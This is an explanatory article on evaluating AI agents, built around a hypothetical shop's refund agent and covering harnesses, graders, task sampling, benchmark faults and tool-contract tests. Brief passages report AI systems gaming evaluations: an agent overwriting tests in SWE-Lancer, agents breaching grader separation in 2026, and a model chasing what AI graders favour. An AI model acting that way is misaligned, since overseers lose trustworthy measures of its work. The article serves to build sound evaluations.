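# Evaluating AI agents: task sets, tool-contract tests, repeated runs, adversarial inputs, trajectory scoring and controlled rollout

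## What an agent evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Tools are functions in other programs that the model can request by name, and they allow its text output to affect other systems. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and a support agent pays out refunds. An agent evaluation gives such a system tasks under controlled conditions and scores its performance.

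Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that tests of earlier language models mostly consisted of one prompt, one response and a check on the response. Agents are harder to test. Each step depends on the results of earlier steps, so a small early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Agents also change files and databases, so the tester has to check those as well as the text. And because a model's output varies, the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

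The software around the model is the *harness*, and it works in a loop. The harness sends the model instructions, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments. The harness, not the model, runs the tool. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next reply. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

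### One run of a refund agent

Take an invented online shop that has handed its refund requests to an agent with five tools:

- `verify_identity` compares the details a customer gives with the customer's account.
- `find_order` fetches an order's contents, price and delivery status.
- `read_policy` returns the shop's refund rules.
- `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer and writes a refund record.
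- `hand_to_human` passes the case to a member of staff.

The first three only read. The other two change something, and one of those changes is a payment.

To test the agent, the shop builds a copy of its order system and fills it with made-up orders. In one test a customer writes that the kettle in order 1187 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. Her message includes her email address and postcode. The database shows the order as delivered, with $42 paid and no refund so far. A successful run then takes four tool calls:

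| Tool call | Result | Change in the database |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity`, with the email address and postcode | The details match the account | None |
| `find_order`, with order number 1187 | One kettle, $42, delivered, no earlier refund | None |
| `read_policy`, for damaged goods | Full refund, no need to send the item back | None |
| `issue_refund`, for order 1187 and $42 | A confirmation number | One new refund record for $42 |

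The agent then writes to the customer, "your refund has been issued", and the run ends. It had no reason to call `hand_to_human`. For some other requests, handing off would be correct, and success would mean an unchanged refunds table and a new case in the staff queue.

A *task* is a test case with a starting state, a request and a success criterion. In this example, order 1187 starts out delivered and not yet refunded, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up with exactly one refund of $42 against that order and no other change. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task, from a clean starting state. The *trajectory* is the full, ordered record of messages, tool calls, arguments and results in a run. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends, which for this agent means the contents of the shop's database. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a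 "transcript", while Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call a single attempt a "sample".

The clean starting state is easy to neglect. If the refund record from an earlier run is still in the database, the criterion is already met, and an agent that never calls `issue_refund` will pass. Leftover data can also give an agent an unfair advantage in less obvious ways. Anthropic saw this on some of its internal tasks, where its model Claude read the version history from earlier runs.

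### Grading the run

An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The refund agent could say "your refund has been issued" when it never called `issue_refund`, called it and overlooked an error in the reply, refunded somebody else's order, or paid twice. A query against the refunds table would fail all four runs, which a check on the message alone would pass.

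The query can also miss failures. If the agent had refunded the kettle without calling `verify_identity`, the database would look the same as it does after the good run, and only the trajectory would show the missing check.

A *grader* scores an outcome or a trajectory, and it can be code, a language model or a person. Code suits the refund record because a few lines can compare the order number and amount with the expected ones and return pass or fail. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. But code is rigid and can reject correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the test, including grading code that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by more digits. After the team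 fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

A database query can't show whether the agent explained the refund clearly or stayed civil with an angry customer. To assess these, a team can use a *judge model*, a language model that scores the trajectory against a written rubric. Judge models can handle open-ended answers and large numbers of runs, but they cost more than code and can give different verdicts on the same trajectory. A team has little reason to trust those verdicts until it has compared them with people's verdicts. Scores may also mislead when an agent is good at producing what a judge model rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not match what the user intended.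 If this one reviewer's impression is right, a judge model's scores can rise without the work improving.

Evaluators check judge models against grades from human domain experts. These experts are slow and expensive, so in practice they grade only a sample of the runs.

Most teams mix the three. Anthropic sketches a test in which a support agent deals with a frustrated customer. Code checks that the refund went through, the ticket is closed, the agent verified the customer's identity, the refund was no more than 100, and the conversation took at most ten turns. A judge model then scores the agent's empathy, the clarity of its explanation and whether it kept to the policy it had looked up. A team can require every grader to pass, or it can add up weighted scores and set a threshold. For refunds, requiring every grader to pass looks safer, since with weighted scores a high mark for empathy could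 offset a refund that never went through.

### The model and the harness together

All of these graders score the combined work of the model and the harness. The CORE-Bench result suggests that the harness can contribute a lot, but the team repaired the grading at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from each change. ARC-AGI-3 offers a cleaner comparison. It is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the benchmark's standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

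The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between requests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, wrote it about an earlier version of the model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

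OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) helps explain why memory matters this much. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tested, therefore had to work out the game again at each move, with a record of its past moves and brief notes but without the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that favour its own models, but the effect was also large in the GPT-6 Astra comparison, which ARC Prize ran itself.

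These figures make it hard to rank models because the scores depend so much on the harness. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness added about eight points, while changing the harness under GPT-6.2 Astra added about thirty. Even the order of the models depends on the harness. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, well above GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, apparently both with adapted harnesses. A score reported without its harness can easily mislead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, based on the 99.9% figure.

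Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses one to compare models through the same neutral interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The shop needs to know how its own agent will do with its own tools, prompt and harness, so it should test the combination it plans to deploy. Suppose an engineer changes the rule for trimming long conversations, and during a long complaint the new rule drops the early message in which the identity check failed. The agent has changed even though the model has not, so last week's results no longer apply to it.

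Milletarì and Kundu put this into a formula. Fix the agent's configuration, meaning the model, the harness and the environment, and fix the grader as well. Each task x then has a success probability

ρ(x) = E[r(x, y)],

where y is a trajectory the agent might produce on that task, r(x, y) is 1 if the trajectory meets the task's criterion and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over all such trajectories, weighted by how likely each one is. The true value is generally unknown, so testers estimate it from the share of runs that succeed. It belongs to the whole arrangement of agent, task and grader. A stricter grader lowers it without any change in the agent, and another agent may find the same task easy. A reported score is hard to interpret, then, unless the versions of the model, harness and grader come with it.

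### Five questions about the same agent

Before the shop lets an agent pay out money, it needs to know more than the agent's success rate, however precise. It has to find out what the agent can do, how consistently it does it, how it behaves in bad conditions, whether a change has made it worse, and whether it is fit for release. An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. An agent that can handle every kind of refund may still get a routine one wrong now and then. Another may be reliable on polite, complete requests but pay twice when the payment system times out. A new prompt may improve the handling of damaged goods and break the handling of late deliveries while the average success rate stays the same. The decision to release also depends on how much harm a wrong refund does and how quickly the shop could undo it, which a success rate doesn't measure.

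Different parts of an evaluation programme address these questions. A representative task set measures what the agent can do. Repeated runs measure its consistency, and the strictest measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. Tests for bad conditions cover tool contracts, which are checkable statements of how each tool should behave, as well as malformed requests, failing tools and hostile text planted in what the agent reads. A regression suite of tasks the agent already handles shows whether a change broke anything. The release decision draws on all these results and on a staged release, in which a small share of real customers gets the new version first. Trajectory scoring and human review make the grades more trustworthy, and cost measurement shows how often the shop can afford to run the evaluations.

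## Building a representative task set

The shop uses the pass rate on test tasks mostly to forecast how many of the next thousand refund requests the agent will handle correctly. That forecast can only be as accurate as the tasks are representative of those requests, so the team decides which requests the forecast should cover before it writes any tasks.

Those requests are the *population*, which the shop might define as every refund request that comes through its chat window in an ordinary month. The team then has to decide whether to include messages in other languages and messages that ask about both a refund and a late parcel. The pass rate won't apply to any requests the team leaves out.

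With enough repeated runs, a team can measure an agent's success rate on a fixed task set to any desired precision, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In their example, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task, which makes up 75% of the population, and 80% of the time on the other kind. Its success rate over the population is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. Even a million runs on a test set with one task of each kind would give an estimate of 50%.

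### Drawing and weighting the tasks

The shop's staff read a month of requests and sort them into groups, or *strata*, by what the agent should do. Of these requests, 70% are routine refunds, 20% are requests that the policy forbids, and 10% are disputes over several orders.

A set of 100 tasks in those proportions would include only ten disputes, so each failure would lower the pass rate for disputes by ten percentage points. The shop therefore uses 40 routine refunds, 30 forbidden requests and 30 disputes. Thirty is still a small sample, and the resulting uncertainty needs separate treatment. Within each group, the shop draws requests at random from its chat logs and support queue, because engineers who pick by hand tend to pick the cases they remember.

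Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds, but early changes to an agent usually have large effects, which a small set can detect. Before launch, developers can draw tasks from the checks they already do by hand. After launch, they can draw them from the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most.

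This is good advice for finding and fixing faults, but a set of past failures is a poor predictor of overall performance. An agent that handled half of them would score 50% and might still satisfy nearly every customer. The shop should label these tasks and leave them out when it estimates success on real traffic. In the figures below, all 100 tasks come from the random draw.

| Group | Share of traffic | Tasks | Pass rate | Expected failures per 1,000 requests |
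|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refunds | 70% | 40 | 95% | 35 |
| Forbidden requests | 20% | 30 | 80% | 40 |
| Disputes over several orders | 10% | 30 | 60% | 40 |

The agent passes 38 + 24 + 18 = 80 of 100 tasks, so it scores 80% if every task counts equally. Weighting each group's pass rate by its share of traffic gives 0.70 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% + 0.10 × 60% = 88.5%.

The shop should use 88.5% to forecast how many requests the agent will handle correctly. The 80% is too low for a forecast because the task set deliberately includes extra hard cases, but it is suitable for comparing two versions of the agent on the same tasks. The decision whether to let the agent handle disputes at all should depend only on its 60% success rate on them. The last column of the table shows that disputes are a tenth of the traffic but cause about a third of the failures, which neither average shows.

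You can also change the weights without rerunning the tests. If disputes rise to 20% after Christmas and routine refunds fall to 60%, the same pass rates for each category give an overall pass rate of 85%.

### Criteria that two experts would agree on

Each logged request then needs a success criterion. Anthropic recommends one that would lead two experts in the field, working separately, to the same verdict on a run. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a jacket she wore once. If one of the shop's refund clerks would grant it and another wouldn't, the policy is unclear, and the shop has to settle the rule before it can grade an agent on it.

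Everything the grader checks should be clear from what the agent can read. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task can break this rule by asking for a script without saying where to save it when the tests check only one location. Anthropic also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. These tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

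Experts can agree on a task and still miss errors in it. Annotators for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, worked double-blind and experts then reviewed the results, yet *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors throughout one of its subsets. Human labels of task quality can also miss problems. In sets of coding tasks, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found some that reviewers had passed as well specified even though the key information was behind a web link, which the model couldn't open without internet access.

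The team therefore also needs a mechanical check. It writes a *reference solution*, a series of actions known to be correct, and runs it through the harness and every grader. For the cracked kettle, this means replaying the four tool calls and sending a suitable closing message. If the solution passes, the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one right answer. The team should then run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it fails.

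These checks take little effort and can remove a lot of tasks. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating graders, ran the supplied solutions of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks against the tasks' own tests. The solutions failed on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one environment wouldn't build, so half the tasks dropped out. Some of these problems may have come from that particular installation rather than the tasks, but either way they would have counted against an agent tested there.

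A grader that accepts one reference solution may still reject other correct answers. For example, a customer in a dispute might be owed $60 for two items, and the agent could send one payment of $60 or separate payments of $42 and $18. The grader must accept both options if the policy allows them. Repeated failures can help identify such grading errors, since Anthropic has found that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard.

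### Requests the agent should turn down

Without the 30 forbidden requests, an agent that paid everybody could get a perfect score. Anthropic met this problem when it built tests for web search in its chatbot. Testing only questions that need a search would have encouraged the model to search for almost everything, so the team added questions it should answer from memory. The shop can do the same with pairs of tasks. Its policy allows 30 days to report damage, so one task could have a customer report it 20 days after delivery and the other 45 days after.

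Sometimes the agent should ask the user what they mean before acting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks, 45 of them ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but the thread holds two messages with that subject. Forwarding either one without asking counts as an unauthorised action. The refund agent faces the same choice when a customer with two kettles on her account writes that "the kettle" is broken.

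Refusals are hard to grade by checking the database, because an agent that does nothing leaves it in the same state as one that correctly refuses. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In the airline part, 38% of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent passes them if the database stays the same. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on the model GPT-4o.

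On the refund set, a silent agent graded this way would pass all 30 forbidden requests and score 30%. To pass those tasks, an agent should have to leave the refunds table unchanged, look up the order and the policy, and tell the customer why she won't get a refund.

### What broken tasks do to a score

Zhu and colleagues turned cases like this into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which centers on two kinds of validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Impossible tasks and shortcuts violate this condition. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Tests that accept wrong answers or reject right ones violate it. The checklist also covers how honestly a benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. Of ten well-known benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven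 with outcome validity and all ten with reporting.

These errors can make scores too high or too low. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it varied its test inputs too little. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, relied on live websites. When those sites changed, 13 of the 46 browser tasks stopped working, and one leading agent's measured score was 28 points too low.

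Other checklist items apply to the refund set too. The shop should freeze the test environment, including the date, or its 20-day-old delivery will eventually fall outside the refund window. It should also investigate odd patterns, such as an agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. Broken tools in the environment can distort scores, so the tools need their own tests.

τ-bench had wrong answer keys as well. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, audited it and published a corrected version. The shop's policy in one retail task allowed exchanges only for a different version of a product, but the answer key exchanged an item for itself. In an airline task the key issued a $150 certificate to a customer who didn't meet the conditions for one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put the toll at 24 of the 50 airline tasks and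 tested their 15 models on the other 26. Compared with the full set, accuracy rose across the board.

The models' confidence also matched their results better on the clean tasks. This makes sense, since an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since repaired many of the tasks with help from outside audits, according to its *𝜏³-Bench*.

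Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a change of harness. Anthropic had found overly precise grading, ambiguous instructions, and tasks with random elements that no agent could reproduce exactly.

SWE-bench Verified shows that careful review at the start may not be enough. It consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates, but stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that six or more engineers re-examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

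Most of the faulty tests were too narrow. One imported the function `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Others were too wide. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and the rate over the whole set is probably much lower. Even so, it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If an agent could pass none of them honestly, its maximum score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

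### Tasks the model has already seen

OpenAI's other reason was *contamination*, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

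To test how much models had been exposed to the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of it.

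Benchmark makers can lower the risk of tasks ending up in training data by writing them privately and password-protecting the files they publish. They can also add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the files and filter them out, though this works only if developers do the filtering.

The shop's tasks come from private logs, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them. A more likely problem is that the shop's engineers overfit the agent's prompt. If they adjust it until most of the 100 tasks pass, it may work better on those tasks than on next month's customer requests. To check for this, the shop needs a *held-out* set, a second batch of tasks drawn in the same way that nobody looks at while working on the agent. If the agent does clearly worse on the held-out set than on the original tasks, the engineers have overfitted. Once they change the prompt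 in response to failures on the held-out set, that set is no longer held out and the shop needs a new one.

### Coverage and difficulty

A random sample of requests represents common ones well but can miss rare combinations of actions. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that benchmark authors miss them too, because they write a story first and then work out which tools it needs, which leads them to repeat the same few patterns.

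Their method, TASTE, works the other way round. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tool names, learning from a language model's judgments of which sequences could plausibly occur. From 2,000 candidates, a clustering step picks a few dozen to about a hundred that differ in structure. A language model then writes a customer, a request and database records to fit each sequence. TASTE checks that each task is solvable by having another agent attempt it, with the right tool calls given as hints in shuffled order and some of their arguments missing. Finally, TASTE makes the tasks harder by making the customers vaguer and less helpful and by adding decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

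Keren and colleagues applied this to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Gemini 3 Flash had scored between 82% and 94% on the existing tasks, depending on the domain and the simulated user, but scored between 28% and 61% on the new ones.

So a high score on an old benchmark may mean only that its tasks have become too easy. The lower figures don't predict results in a real business either, because TASTE deliberately makes tasks harder as well as changing the range of tool combinations, and its proportions aren't based on any company's traffic. The shop could do something similar on a smaller scale by listing the tool sequences its 100 tasks require and looking for gaps. Perhaps no task needs two refunds in one conversation, or a refund followed by a handover to staff. Tasks written to fill these gaps are best kept separate from the weighted set, since nobody knows how often such requests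 arrive.

### Simulated customers

Most refund conversations take several turns, so the test needs someone to play the customer, usually a second language model with instructions such as "your kettle arrived cracked, you want your money back, and you don't remember the order number". The model is cheap to run and can hold thousands of conversations overnight, but it is easier to deal with than real customers are.

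Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

The transcripts suggest why. Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might write only that she needs help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often, and people complained more. But the participants were paid volunteers playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake may be even harder to handle.

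The gap varies, so the shop can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the same agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with people in the United States on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of that rise is to be expected, because tasks chosen for consistent failure tend to look better on any retest, but the fall on the middling tasks is harder to explain away.

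The agent also succeeded on more tasks for White speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The simulator was a worse stand-in for the second group. A shop that tests only with simulated customers could miss a difference of that size.

Better instructions to the simulator may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt based on their findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. A simulator can seem realistic on average but go wrong in a single conversation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulators with 351 real sessions and found that any single kind of measure can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal or ignores a constraint. Sierra audited its own simulators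 and found some that ended conversations too early. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, Sierra now ties the simulated user to the state of the test environment, so that the user can't report a phone setting that doesn't exist.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for most runs, then having people play the customer in a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks from every group to see whether the conclusions hold. This is a sensible approach for the shop. Until then, its 88.5% is a forecast only for customers who behave like the simulator.

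### Separate runs and a grader out of reach

Runs can be affected by leftover records from earlier runs and by other runs happening at the same time. If two simultaneous runs share a database, one agent may find the other's refund on order 1187 and rightly decline to pay again, and the grader will mark it wrong. Anthropic notes that when runs fail together because a shared machine has run out of memory, the failures are not independent. If ten runs fail this way, the shop has evidence of only one fault. Each run should get a fresh copy of the database and enough computing resources of its own.

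The agent must also have no access to the answers or the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. In 2026, AI agents breached the separation between agent and grader during real evaluations. The refund agent should therefore have only its five tools. The expected outcomes and the grading code should be on a separate system, which inspects the database only after the run has ended and the agent can no longer act.

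## Testing whether the tools do what they say

The shop needs to test the refund agent's tools separately from the agent. The agent can change the shop's database only through these tools, and the grader reads the resulting state. If `issue_refund` pays the wrong amount, the agent fails a task it handled correctly. If the tool confirms a payment it never made, the agent tells the customer that the refund went through when it didn't.

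The model can't do this checking itself. It sees a tool's name, its *input schema* (a machine-readable list of arguments and their types) and a description in ordinary language, but not the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often description and code disagree. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for offering tools to models. They count a tool as inconsistent if

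Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim,

where Φ is the tool's function, Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, and the subscripts separate what the description claims from what the code does. In other words, the tool does a different job from the one described, or it has a side effect that the description leaves out.

A language model compared each tool's description with its code and judged 1,907 tools (9.93%) inconsistent. About a third of the servers had at least one such tool. Most often, the description included something the code couldn't do, and about a quarter of the cases were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. When people checked 200 verdicts of each kind, they overturned 8 of the "inconsistent" ones and 5 of the "consistent" ones. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, the true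 number of inconsistent tools is nearer 2,200. Most of these mismatches probably come from careless or outdated documentation, though attackers also write false descriptions on purpose.

A *tool contract* is a checkable statement of what a tool accepts, what it changes, what it leaves alone and how it reports errors. The idea comes from *design by contract*, in which programmers write down what must be true before a piece of code runs and what it guarantees afterwards. Bertrand Meyer set out this approach in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992). Similarly, teams that build software from many services use programs such as Pact to test the contract between a service and the programs that call it.

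### A contract for `issue_refund`

The shop's contract for its riskiest tool might look like this:

| Clause | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Input schema | An order number and a positive dollar amount | Leave out the amount and expect an error |
| Preconditions | The order exists, and the amount is no more than the customer paid minus earlier refunds | Ask for $43 on order 1187 and expect an error |
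| Promised effects | One new refund record and one payment, both for the requested amount | Ask for $42 and look for both |
| Unchanged state | No other order, refund or customer record changes | Compare all other records before and after |
| Arguments that must matter | A different amount or order number leads to a different refund | Refund $10 in one copy of the database and $20 in another, then compare |
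| Error signals | A confirmation number comes back if and only if the payment went through, and a refused call changes nothing | Compare the reply with the records in every test |
| Repeated call | A second call with the same order number and amount returns the first confirmation number and pays nothing more | Refund $18 twice on a $60 order and expect one payment |
| Reset | Resetting the test database restores its starting state | Compare it with the first snapshot |

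All but the last of these tests work the same way. A short script builds a fresh copy of the database, saves a snapshot, calls the tool directly, saves a second snapshot and compares the two. After a correct $42 refund on order 1187, the only differences should be the new refund record and a matching entry in the log of a stand-in payment service. The test doesn't call a language model, so it is quick and cheap to run, and the agent can't have caused a failure.

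The payment log matters because the refunds table is only the shop's own record. If the tool recorded a refund but the payment then failed, a grader that checked only the table would pass the run.

The test values matter too. If the tool ignores the amount and always refunds the full price, a $42 refund on the kettle would pass the test, and only a partial refund would reveal the fault. The repeated-call test also needs a partial refund, because on order 1187 the price limit alone would stop a second $42 refund. Under the clause, if a customer returns two $18 items from one order, the tool can't distinguish the second refund from a repeat of the first. The shop must then pay the $36 in a single refund or add an argument that identifies each request.

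Programmers call an operation *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. MCP lets developers label their tools as idempotent, read-only or destructive, but the standard treats all these labels as hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so evaluators still need to test whether a tool behaves as labeled.

The contract doesn't include the identity check because `issue_refund` doesn't enforce it. The agent is responsible for the check, so the shop has to look for it in the trajectory.

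### Broken tools in published benchmarks

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) used contracts to audit 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks. Nineteen came from τ²-bench's customer-service tasks; seven from AgentDojo, which tests agents' security; five from MM-ToolSandbox, which tests tool use with images as well as text; and three from MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic health records. The researchers confirmed seven tool defects and one fault in a grader.

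Each clause in Bellibatlu and colleagues' contracts cites the text it comes from, if there is any. Benchmarks have to simplify the real world, so the audit needed a rule for telling a reasonable shortcut from a defect. They accept any simplification described in text the agent can read. A note in the source code doesn't count, because the agent never sees it.

They sorted violations into six classes, each with its own test on the state before the call, the state after it, the arguments and the reply:

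| Class | What the checker looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The reply reports success, but the promised change is missing | MedAgentBench's tool for writing to patient records |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool should refuse the call but goes ahead, or changes something anyway | τ²-bench's `refuel_data` |
| Ignored argument | Different values for an argument lead to the same state | AgentDojo's car rental tool, which never stores the end time |
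| Partial effect | Some promised changes happen and others don't | τ²-bench's `cancel_reservation`, which never releases the seats |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls breaks a rule that should always hold | None found |
| Reset leak | The state after a reset differs from the starting state | None found |

τ²-bench's `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation includes the condition "Line status must be Active", but someone had commented out the code that checks it. The checker looked through the test database for a line that broke the rule and found a suspended one. It then asked for 40 GB. The tool should have returned an error and changed nothing. Instead, the data allowance went from 0 to 40 GB, an $80 charge appeared on a draft bill and the reply reported success.

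The clearest case is MedAgentBench. When an agent tries to write to a patient's record, for example to order a drug, it receives the reply "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark performs the write. This design is deliberate and the MedAgentBench paper describes it, although nothing the agent reads mentions it. Half of the 300 tasks ask for a write. The grader relies on the success message and checks the content of the agent's request, but never checks the record for the write. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request. That is a useful skill, but a reader could easily take the figures to mean that the records ended up correct.

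### Why more runs don't help

Repeating an evaluation shows how much the agent varies, but it doesn't reveal a tool defect that is the same in every run. In a thousand runs of a MedAgentBench write task, every correct request would produce the same success message, and the grader would accept it each time. The extra runs would make the estimated success rate more precise without correcting for the defect.

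A faulty tool could make the shop's agent look better or worse than it is. If `issue_refund` always refunded the full price, the agent would pass the kettle task every time but fail every task that called for a partial refund, and the team would probably blame the model.

Not every defect affects a score. In 1,135 of τ²-bench's 2,285 telecom tasks, the grader reads data that the fault in `refuel_data` can alter, but none of the reference solutions adds data to a suspended line. To test that case, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool and added steps to suspend the line beforehand and restore it afterwards. The grader gave all 1,120 full marks, but failed every one after they repaired the tool so that it refused the call. They built these paths by hand, so the experiment can't show how often a real agent would take one.

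### What the checker missed

Seven defects in 34 tools is not a general rate, because the team chose two of the benchmarks for defects it already knew about. The team then tested every state-changing tool only for AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 did not match their documentation.

The true number could be higher, since the checker misses many faults. When the team planted 51 faults in the real tools, the checker caught 11 and missed 33. The other 7 ended in errors or couldn't be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause that covered the fault, but no test call produced a difference in behaviour. Some of those faults may have been harmless, and others probably needed particular values to show up, as with the partial refund.

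On τ²-bench, 96 of 180 clause results were "untestable" because no call had reached the state needed to test the clause. The team counted these separately. A report that listed only violations would make untested clauses look sound.

False alarms were less of a problem. All 25 flags the checker raised in the planted-fault tests, which also covered a small practice system, were correct. But it flagged two of five harmless cases that the team had designed to look like faults. In one, it booked a hotel twice with the same date written in two formats, got the same result both times and flagged the tool for ignoring the date.

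People found most of the original defects by reading the source code, and the checker then confirmed those it could test. Its best independent result was in a further set of 12 AgentDojo tools, where it found that cancelled calendar events still appeared in searches. The shop has only five tools, so it can use both methods. Somebody should read the code and choose test values by hand, and the automated tests can then catch later changes.

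### Tools that only read

`find_order` shouldn't change the database, so comparing snapshots tests little of what it does. Its faults are likely to be in the reply. For example, it might return only the first ten items of a long order, and the agent would then tell the customer that the eleventh wasn't in the order.

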